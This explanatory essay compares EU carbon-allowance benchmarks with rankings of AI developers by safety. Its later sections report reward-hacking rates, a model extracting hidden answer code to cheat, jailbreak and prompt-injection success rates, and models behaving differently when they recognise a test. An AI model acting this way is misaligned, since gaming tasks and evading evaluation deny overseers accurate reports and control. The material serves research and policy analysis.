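The clearest test of the independence property comes from electricity. In 2013 most power companies went from receiving nearly all their allowances free to receiving none free. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) studied this change using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over the same period. The evidence suggests that emissions did not depend on the allocation, either overall or for larger emitters. Companies bought more allowances to make up for the loss, as the theory predicts.

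The property may not hold for small emitters. In the 2021 version of the paper, Zaklan wrote that it fails for them. In the published version, Zaklan calls the evidence suggestive and attributes the difference between small and large emitters to trading costs or behavioural bias. Small emitters produce too little of the sector's emissions to change the overall result. In a plain-language summary, Zaklan explains that a link between allocation and emissions would be a sign of friction in the allowance market.

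Zaklan's study covers power companies, which trade energy every day and can mostly pass on their carbon costs. A brickworks with one kiln and no trader is more like the small emitters in the study. The study also examines the complete loss of free allowances, rather than their allocation by benchmark.

Earlier studies disagree on whether allocation affects emissions. Marchioro's working paper on French industry, *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, counts Reguant and Ellerman's 2008 study of Spain's national allocation plan among those supporting the view that it doesn't. Marchioro groups Venmans (2016), who studied how surplus allowances and uncertain prices affect investment, with the behavioural and managerial research that challenges this view. According to Kuneman and colleagues, Venmans's work suggests that price uncertainty may strengthen the endowment effect, particularly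 when allowances are very expensive or very cheap, as they were for much of Phase 3.

### Italy's new entrants

Most studies of industrial emissions compare companies inside the system with similar ones outside it. Guerriero and Pacelli (2023), in *Emissions Abatement*, report that these studies consistently find the system reduced emissions by 8 to 10 percent. That estimate combines the effects of the whole system, including the carbon price, and many of the studies cover only the years before benchmarks were introduced.

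Guerriero and Pacelli's own study addresses the question more directly because it uses data on the tonnes that Italian plants produced, which few researchers have been able to see. They compared plants in four industries that lost a large share of their free allowances in 2013 (paper, glass, food and textiles) with plants in three that did not (steel, refining and ceramics). The data cover 658 plants between 2005 and 2019.

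The loss of free allowances lowered emission intensity by an estimated 0.054 tonnes per tonne of product (standard error 0.017), about an eighth of the earlier level in the industries concerned. The averages implied by the estimated coefficients look less impressive.

| | Emission intensity before 2013 | From 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries that lost many allowances | 0.426 | 0.436 |
| Industries that lost few or none | 0.225 | 0.290 |

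The estimate is negative because the other group became dirtier, not because the industries that lost allowances became cleaner. For ceramics, the study gives a different reason, which is that output fell and a kiln that has to stay hot emits more per tonne when it is half empty.

Among the 129 plants that had been in the system since 2005, average intensity was stable in the industries that lost allowances. Plants that joined in 2013 were cleaner than the established ones in those industries, but relatively dirty in the other group of industries. Guerriero and Pacelli conclude that cutting free allowances gave existing plants no direct incentive to reduce emissions, but encouraged cleaner producers to enter.

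The first half of that conclusion agrees with the independence property and seems reasonable, but the second half is doubtful. Food companies made up 38 percent of all the newcomers and about four-fifths of those in the industries that lost allowances, while the established plants in those industries all made paper or glass. The comparison is therefore largely between food factories and paper mills or glassworks, so it is weak evidence about whether the newcomers were clean compared with plants making the same products. Plants that joined the system in 2013 may also have been built earlier.

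### French plants with deeper cuts

Marchioro compares French plants only with others in the same activity, such as cement making. The study covers 517 industrial plants that were in the system in 2005 and still there in 2013, with data up to 2020. Marchioro defines a deep cut as a fall in a plant's free allowances between 2012 and 2013 of at least the median for its activity. There were 262 plants with deep cuts and 255 others, and 90 of the 517 received more allowances than before.

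The baseline year is 2010 because the Commission published the rules in April 2011 and companies might have reacted immediately. The two groups' emissions followed similar paths between 2005 and 2010 but diverged from 2011. Plants with deep cuts reduced their emissions by 10 to 17 percent more than the others, depending on which other characteristics the model controls for, and plants with the deepest cuts reduced their emissions most.

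These estimates leave out closed plants, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A second model counts a closed plant as emitting nothing and gives more weight to large emitters. In this model, the difference is 28.5 percent for all plants and 19.4 percent for those that stayed open. Closures therefore explain about 9 of the 28.5 points, or roughly a third. Marchioro puts the share at 36 percent, calculated by comparing the model's raw coefficients.

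Some of the remaining reduction came from production moving between plants. Plants with deep cuts reduced emissions more if their owner had other plants. When Marchioro added up each company's emissions, the effect was weaker and less certain, which suggests that higher emissions at sister plants offset about 30 to 40 percent of the reduction at the affected plants. That share may overlap with the closures, since a company can shut one plant and move its work to another. If the two don't overlap, only about a third of the original effect came from plants that cut emissions without closing or moving production elsewhere.

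Even that third may not reflect cleaner production. Marchioro had no figures for tonnes produced, and so could not distinguish a plant that made 15 percent less cement from one that made the same amount with 15 percent less carbon.

The effect is also surprisingly large for the money involved. Marchioro gives the example of two cement works that each received about 323,000 to 324,000 free allowances a year in Phase 2. In 2013 one received 274,256, a cut of 15.2 percent, and the other 258,552, a cut of 20.2 percent. The median cut in cement was 17.9 percent, so the first plant is in the comparison group and the second is in the group with deep cuts. The difference between them is about 15,700 allowances, worth some €126,000 at €8 each. For a plant of that size, that is about 35 cents per tonne of clinker, which seems too little to make a company rebuild a kiln.

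Most plants did not need to buy allowances straight away either. On average, they held more spare allowances than they used in a year. If paying the bill spurred managers to act, plants with large stocks should have reacted less, but Marchioro found little difference between plants with large and small stocks. This is evidence against the Commission's idea that free allowances make cutting emissions less urgent by reducing the cash a plant needs.

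The gap between the two groups has other possible explanations. Deep cuts went mainly to plants that were dirty for their product. Such plants may be older, and the weak economy after 2011 may have hurt them more. Some plants in the comparison group may also have raised output to stay above the activity thresholds, as Branger and colleagues found for cement. Marchioro argues that such behaviour makes the estimates too low, because those plants avoided a deep cut. But their extra output also raised the comparison group's emissions, which makes the estimates too high. The effect is probably small in France, since the cement study found its clearest evidence in countries such as Spain and Greece.

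I trust the direction of the result more than its size. Deeper cuts in free allowances probably did go with lower emissions at the affected plants, contrary to what the independence property predicts for plants that stay open. But we can't tell from the study how much of this came from cleaner production.

### Which plants left

Of the 517 plants, 77 left the system between 2013 and 2020. Marchioro checked press articles, company websites and official inspection records to find out why.

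| What happened | Plants |
|---|---|
| The plant shut down | 30 |
| It stayed open with less than 20 megawatts of combustion capacity | 23 |
| It merged with another plant | 10 |
| Unknown | 14 |

The system covers combustion plants of 20 megawatts or more, and the capacities of those 23 plants cluster just below that threshold, which suggests that some owners downsized to leave the system. These plants still burn fuel, but their emissions no longer appear in the registry. The share of the reduction that Marchioro attributes to closures therefore includes some emissions that continued outside the system.

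At any given time, plants with deep cuts were about 70 percent more likely to leave than the others. Those that were their owner's only plant were 2.6 times as likely. For full shutdowns, in which Marchioro includes the unknown cases, the ratio was between 1.9 and 2.5. Marchioro can't check whether these plants were already more likely to close before 2013, because the study includes only plants that survived until then. She calls this part of the evidence suggestive.

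A plant could suffer a deep cut because it was dirty for its product or because its government had been generous in Phase 2. Marchioro separates the two causes with a formula. For a plant on the carbon leakage list,

new allocation / old allocation = 0.9427 / (*g* × *θ*)

Here 0.9427 is the 2013 correction factor, *g* is the plant's past emission intensity divided by its benchmark, and *θ* is its Phase 2 allocation divided by its past emissions. Suppose both cement works from the earlier example received 5 percent more allowances in Phase 2 than they needed to cover their past emissions, so *θ* is 1.05. The cleaner one emits 0.75 tonnes per tonne of clinker against a benchmark of 0.766, so *g* is 0.98 and its allocation falls by 8 percent. The dirtier one emits 0.85 tonnes, so *g* is 1.11 and its allocation falls by 19 percent.

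Only *g* predicted which plants would leave. A plant with twice the *g* of another was about a third more likely to leave, while generous past allocation made no measurable difference. The result is weaker for full shutdowns, and the risk of shutdown was highest for dirty plants that had received generous allocations in Phase 2.

This is the most direct evidence that the benchmarks changed European industry, but it depends on only about 26 plants. The formula doesn't work for the 259 plants that the system lists under fuel combustion, and those account for 51 of the 77 exits.

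Dirty plants would face the same disadvantage if every plant had to buy all its allowances. A dirty cement works would pay more per tonne of clinker than a clean one, and the gap would be as large as under a common benchmark. Either way, the dirty plant would be more likely to close. Grandfathering had hidden this disadvantage by giving each plant roughly enough allowances to cover its emissions, and benchmarks brought it back.

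*From Free to Fee* (Alder, Franzmeyer and Hattemer, 2025) studies how companies responded to losing free allowances. According to Marchioro, it finds that these companies' emissions fell, and explains this with a model in which losing allowances raises a company's fixed costs, so the company drops its least productive products. Dropping a product lowers a company's emissions without improving any of its processes. The sample contains only companies that were present throughout, so it cannot show closures.

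Closing dirty plants makes an industry cleaner per tonne if cleaner plants take over their customers. In French industries that had deeper cuts, emissions became more concentrated in a few large plants, though Marchioro could compare only eleven industries. The average surviving plant emitted slightly more than before. Marchioro interprets this as larger, more efficient plants expanding when smaller ones left. Without production data, it is equally possible that some production moved to plants outside the EU, and Marchioro acknowledges that this leakage cannot be ruled out.

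### Flat emissions, falling averages

Benchmark allocation was supposed to encourage cuts, but the European Court of Auditors reports that industrial emissions remained relatively stable in Phase 3. Emissions from power stations, which had lost their free allowances, fell in the same years, though power companies had easier options, such as replacing coal with gas or subsidised wind power. Total industrial emissions also depend on how much factories produce, so they could have stayed flat because plants became cleaner while output grew, or because neither changed.

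The auditors still concluded that benchmarks gave companies "significant incentives" to improve their energy efficiency. They inferred this from the design of the method, since they found that the Commission had not measured the effect. In Phase 3, the law did not require anyone to collect the information needed to measure it.

The Commission has one series of measurements, the averages for the top ten percent of installations. By 2021-2022 the averages for refineries and grey cement clinker were about 15 and 10 percent below the Phase 3 values. The benchmarks may not have caused these declines, because the averages can fall for other reasons.

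Changes in definitions account for some of the largest falls in benchmark values, such as the one for iron ore. Where the Phase 3 value came from the technical literature, as it did for coke, the apparent fall is the difference between an engineering estimate and a later measurement.

Closing the dirtiest plants can also lower the average of the best tenth. On the curve of twenty plants, the best tenth is two plants, and their average is 0.70. If the ten dirtiest plants close, the best tenth of the remaining ten is one plant, at 0.60. The benchmark data would show a 14 percent improvement although none of the remaining plants had changed anything.

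The price of allowances also rose from less than €10 for much of Phase 3 to around €80 in 2022, which would have given plants a reason to cut emissions under any method of allocation. And the averages cover only the cleanest plants. A benchmark is meant to put pressure on the rest, which could have made no cuts at all without affecting the averages.

Among three products, the one with the most generous Phase 3 benchmark improved the most between 2016-2017 and 2021-2022. Most coke plants beat their benchmark, and the average emissions intensity of the best plants still fell by 8 percent. Almost no hot metal plant could reach its benchmark, and the best plants' average rose by 2 percent. Refineries, whose benchmark was between these two in strictness, improved by less than 2 percent. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if strict benchmarks made plants cleaner, but three products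 with such different technology prove very little.

A proper comparison would follow individual plants over time and include those in the middle of the curve. The data now exist, because operators have had to report verified production and emissions for each sub-installation since Phase 4 began. The Commission told the auditors that these reports would let it assess whether free allocation gives industry an incentive to decarbonise.

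## How are AI developers ranked by safety, and what is being measured?

AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Several organisations rank them by safety, but there are no verified figures like those that EU plants report. Most rankings grade what a company has written, promised or disclosed. A few come closer to measuring safety by testing the models directly, but even these don't measure how much harm a model does in use.

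### Grades from a panel of experts

The broadest ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a new edition about twice a year. The latest, from July 2026, covers nine companies.

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. They also surveyed the nine companies, five of which answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains. The table shows the overall result and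 two of the domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

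Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on a shared test, such as Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which covers robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour. The others mostly concern a company's documents, procedures and public record. They include whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, has a good whistleblowing policy, signed the EU's code of practice for AI, and answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore raise its grade without changing any of its models.

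Meta, for example, ranks fourth overall, but on Current Harms alone it would rank behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and level with DeepSeek.

Some of the gaps are also tiny. Suppose four experts graded Alibaba Cloud in one domain. If one of them had given it a D instead of a D-, its domain score would have been 0.075 higher and its overall score about 0.013 higher, which would probably have put it ahead of Z.ai.

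Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, criticized Anthropic's first place, contrasting it with reports linking the company's technology to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

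The institute's experts had also criticised Anthropic's military work, and the 2026 edition added indicators for military use and major safety incidents. But these indicators belong to a single domain, Current Harms, which makes up a sixth of the score. If every expert had failed Anthropic in that domain, its overall score would have been about 2.2, and it would still have ranked second.

Other critics doubt that the ranking is a good guide to the models themselves. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production. One of the institute's own experts warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market a product as safer than its rivals even though the difference is marginal for the largest risks. The institute accepts much of this criticism. It says good test results are a minimum, and it says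 it plans to cover more of the harms that are difficult to measure.

### Ratings of policies and disclosure

SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates companies on their published safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. SaferAI's staff grade how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. They last updated the ratings in July 2026. In the 2025 ratings, Anthropic led with 35 percent, ahead of OpenAI (33), Meta (22), Google DeepMind (20) and xAI (18), and SaferAI considered all of them weak.

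SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said in 2025 that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. Penalising this is reasonable, but it means the rating measures commitments more than practice.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators, and some of its evidence, for the Safety Frameworks domain. Its experts do their own scoring, but the shared inputs make agreement between the two rankings weaker confirmation than it looks.

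*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks in finer detail, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with a supporting quotation and a reason, so a reader can check the grading against the text. The scores still measure what the documents commit companies to do.

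The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that in the latest edition, which covers 2025, IBM came first with 95 points, xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. It also notes that a model can perform well when its developer discloses little, or poorly when its developer discloses a lot.

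The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had also added new questions and new companies. If ten companies average 58 and three newcomers each score 20, the average drops to 49 even if no company discloses less. The EU's iron ore average fell for a similar reason when the Commission widened the product definition.

### Harm per unit of what?

For an AI developer, the nearest counterpart to emission intensity would be harm divided by use.

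Suppose developer A's models are involved in ten serious incidents in a year, over a billion conversations, and developer B's in five, over 100 million. A has twice as many incidents, but B's rate is five times as high. The Safety Index records publicly reported incidents without dividing them by use, so a popular product has more chances to lose marks. Outsiders couldn't easily calculate the rates themselves, because use and impact after release are among the subjects companies disclose less about, according to the transparency researchers.

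The top of the fraction is even harder to measure, because nobody has an accepted way to convert a stolen password, a suicide and help with a biological weapon into one unit, as carbon dioxide equivalent does for greenhouse gases. The harms that worry the institute's experts most, such as people losing control of very capable AI systems, have not happened. Every company's rate for those harms is zero, which is little evidence of how likely they are. This is a fair reason to grade policies and precautions, since a ranking based on past harm would leave out the largest risks.

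It is also unclear which company should answer for which harms. EU rules specify, sometimes awkwardly, which plant is responsible for heat or electricity that crosses a plant's boundary. For AI, the institute's experts decided this case by case. Some marked Google DeepMind down for lawsuits over Character.ai, a chatbot company. There is no rule for "open-weight" models either, which anyone can download, alter and run. Use of models inside the company is another gap. OpenAI indicated that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

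The institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling careless companies from merely secretive ones. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. EU rules for incomplete production records were stricter, requiring operators to fill gaps with deliberately low estimates.

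Finally, there are few developers to rank. The best tenth of nine companies is one company, as it is for phenol and acetone. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists only twelve developers with published safety policies. If Anthropic dropped out of the Safety Index, the top score would fall from 2.66 to 2.28, even though no company had become less safe.

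### The same test on several developers' models

Some organisations avoid relying on company documents by running one test on everyone's models.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of running several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. The researchers looked for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber weapons. Developing one that worked against xAI's Grok 4.5 in every area they tested cost $58. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

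This ranking has a unit of measurement, and the companies didn't supply the data. But FAR.AI measures the cost using its own tools, and a skilled attacker could probably find more weaknesses. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor and says that a model without a known jailbreak is not certified secure.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is broader, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, writes the tests and runs new models on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, for example by exploiting a loophole in how the task is scored. Here is how often some of the 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios, from the tracker and from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

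| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 percent |

A developer's rank depends heavily on which of its models is used to represent it. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. A company-wide figure would have to weight models by use, which requires data that companies mostly keep private.

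The order also changes with the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Argon and 2.5 percent against Carbon, compared with 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Combining these results into one ranking of companies would require deciding how much prompt injection matters relative to cheating.

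The closest thing to an emission intensity comes from Gray Swan's public contests. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8 percent per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3 percent, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4 percent. These are failures per unit of activity, all counted the same way, but the activity is unusual because contestants could win prizes for breaking the models. The contest measures how well safeguards hold under attack, but not how often people attack them in ordinary use.

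Even a simple success rate depends on what counts as one try. If each attempt had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 35 percent of the time. So a rate per attempt can't be compared directly with a rate "within 15 attacks".

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of models' training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. It is developing twelve new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it ranks. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and Nvidia's poor results don't suggest favouritism.

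Academic researchers also build shared tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from several developers on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that evaluates the work.

### One model, three scores

In June, METR (2026) showed how much a counting rule can change a result. It was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such runs.

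| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure for Sol, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, and METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

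None of the three rules is obviously right. When a model cheats, the run doesn't show whether it can do the task. Leaving those runs out isn't neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

The time horizon measures capability, but it matters for safety because developers' frameworks require stronger precautions above certain levels of capability. A rule that lowers the estimate makes a model look less dangerous. METR applies its usual rule to every model, just as the EU counts biomass emissions as zero for every plant. A uniform rule can affect some participants far more than others, as it did for wood-burning mills and for a model that cheats a lot.

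METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When models recognise the test

A gas meter gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model can notice signs that it is being tested, such as made-up data or an obstacle that looks planted, and may behave differently as a result.

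Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models for OpenAI and compared how often they respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

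All six models behaved worse in a test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was about. Runs succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings. The rate was 22.8 percent when the model guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions, and so presumably ignored the warning as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was in a test, its score did not change significantly. Telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially.

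These gaps are large enough to distort a ranking. Suppose two models both respect warnings 80 percent of the time in real use, but one has the smallest gap in the study and the other the largest. They would score 69.8 and 42.6 percent in the test, and a reader would conclude that one was much safer. The study covers only six models, and its test cases match the real ones only approximately.

Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6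 times as often with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The same post reports early results from another cheating benchmark, in which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2. Gray Swan has the two tied at 4.1 percent. The scenarios differ, so both results may be accurate.

Some of the models in a comparison may recognise tests while others don't, and this can change quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. The finding came from Neo Research, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. OpenAI said in December that a test that seems realistic to one generation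 of models can look artificial to the next. A ranking that keeps the same test for years to make its results comparable may therefore measure something different each year.

OpenAI also uses AI agents with a lot of computing power to search its models for misbehaviour. This finds problems that fixed tests miss, but according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often the problems occur in real use either.

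Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A very good score would then be hard to interpret without access to the developer's internal systems.

### What supporters say rankings achieve

Supporters don't usually claim that the rankings measure harm. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's aims as improving companies' risk management and making the companies more accountable. Grading a company's policies makes sense for those aims because managers can change policies directly.

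The Future of Life Institute argues that its survey gives the public information it would not otherwise have. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it a win for transparency when five companies took part in the survey for the first time. Five took part again in 2026, but xAI was not one of them. The institute also keeps most of its indicators the same between editions, so that readers can see when a company does worse than before.

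Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes its tracker will start a "race to the top". He says companies that run an open-weight model on their own computers want to know how it behaves by default. FAR.AI suggests governments could require a minimum standard of safeguards when they buy AI systems. Some other developer already uses a defence against each weakness FAR.AI found, so developers with weaker safeguards would not need to invent new ones.

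It is hard to tell whether rankings have changed what companies do. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, its four highest-ranked companies, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to agreed danger levels. They might have retreated further without the publicity, but the record contains no evidence of this. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and its grade rose from D to D+. It may have wanted a better grade, but American and European legal deadlines were also approaching, and several other developers updated their frameworks around the same time.

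## What would follow from granting AI developers risk allowances by rank?

The EU used a ranking of factories to help share out a fixed number of permits, and a government could try something similar with AI developers. It would decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in total and divide that among the companies, with larger shares for those that had shown they were safer. Each share would be a risk allowance, a permission to impose a stated part of the accepted risk. The argument for this has four premises:

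1. Developing very capable AI exposes the public to some risk of catastrophe, and a government can decide how much to accept.
2. The government can divide that total among developers.
3. Outside assessors can tell which developers are safer.
4. If safer developers get more, they will do more of the work, and the others will have a reason to catch up.

Suppose the government accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year from two developers, A and B. Each large training run adds 0.05 percentage points of risk if A does it and 0.10 if B does. If they split the total equally, A can do ten runs and B five. If A gets 0.8 percentage points for ranking first and B gets 0.2, A can do sixteen runs and B two. Allocating by rank therefore allows eighteen runs instead of fifteen for the same total risk.

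The EU never allocated allowances by rank. Its clean plants gain only by needing fewer allowances, but if AI developers received risk allowances by rank, a safer developer would also get more of them.

### Proposals that come close

No one seems to have published exactly this proposal. The nearest is Christoph's (2026) World Economic Forum essay, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. Under its proposal, a regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need permits for what they used. Independent evaluations would give each developer a risk multiplier. To illustrate with invented numbers, a run using 100 units of computing would take 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. Developers could trade the permits.

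This is closer to the EU's method than allocation by rank, because the safer developer needs fewer permits but doesn't get a larger grant. The multiplier could also depend only on a developer's own results, with no ranking. Christoph says that compute is not the same as harm, and warns that developers might split training runs to stay below the threshold. He also points out that emissions covered by the EU system have fallen by about 47 percent. That is some evidence that caps and prices work, but little evidence that benchmarks do, since industrial emissions stayed roughly flat in Phase 3.

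The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. One is a ceiling on the existential risk each company may impose, such as 1 percent a month. Existential risk here means mainly the risk that AI permanently takes control from humanity. Third-party assessors would estimate each company's risk, and every company would face the same ceiling.

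Other proposals would allocate permits by price. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the same group imagines countries capping their production of robots and computing hardware and auctioning tradable permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would issue "AI Allowances" for the computation used to serve customers, with the aim of improving efficiency and widening access. It would leave the training of new models uncapped.

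Some proposals reward evidence of safety without dividing a fixed total of risk allowances among developers. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* describes a system in which companies would need permission for training runs above a certain size and would get it if they were trusted and accepted oversight. *Liability for misuse of models* describes Dean Ball's proposal to protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they choose to meet the standards of a government-licensed private body.

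### A total that doesn't depend on the ranking

The benchmarks only divided part of a cap that EU legislators had already set. If a regulator ranked AI developers and then gave each a generous allowance, the total accepted risk would be the sum of those allowances, just as the emissions cap in Phases 1 and 2 was the sum of the allowances granted.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that this is a problem because each company would still gain as much from going faster while bearing only part of the risk its speed adds.

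Gan's model compares three paths from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If three companies race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If each must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety but can still race, the chance is 53.6 percent. Under a common limit on research into stronger models, the transition takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. These figures depend on judgements that nobody can check, including the 75 percent, which comes from the AI Futures Project. But they illustrate how the chance of catastrophe could stay high even if every company put more effort into safety.

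A ceiling for each company doesn't limit total risk either. If the monthly risks of all companies sum to *H* over some period, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Three companies at 1 percent a month reach *H* = 0.51 after 17 months, a probability of 40 percent. Six companies at the same ceiling reach 1.02, or 64 percent. Dividing a fixed total among the companies avoids this, because each new company makes the other shares smaller.

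The AI Futures Project also uses 40 percent as its example of what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The group calls its monthly ceiling enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation rule, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. So even a total set in advance may reflect what competitors will tolerate more than what the public would accept.

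### The best developer may still be unsafe

The EU's cap limited total emissions, so the climate was no worse off when the best blast furnaces turned out to emit 1.36 tonnes per tonne of hot metal. By contrast, a developer's rank would give it permission to do something dangerous, even though the top grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest index was only a C+. With so few developers, the top-ranked company alone would set the standard for everyone.

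One remedy is a minimum that doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds, which companies could exceed, and a shared way of measuring them. Companies' current thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm it would enable, while Anthropic dropped cyber from its thresholds in February 2026. So the same model could require stronger precautions at one company but not at another.

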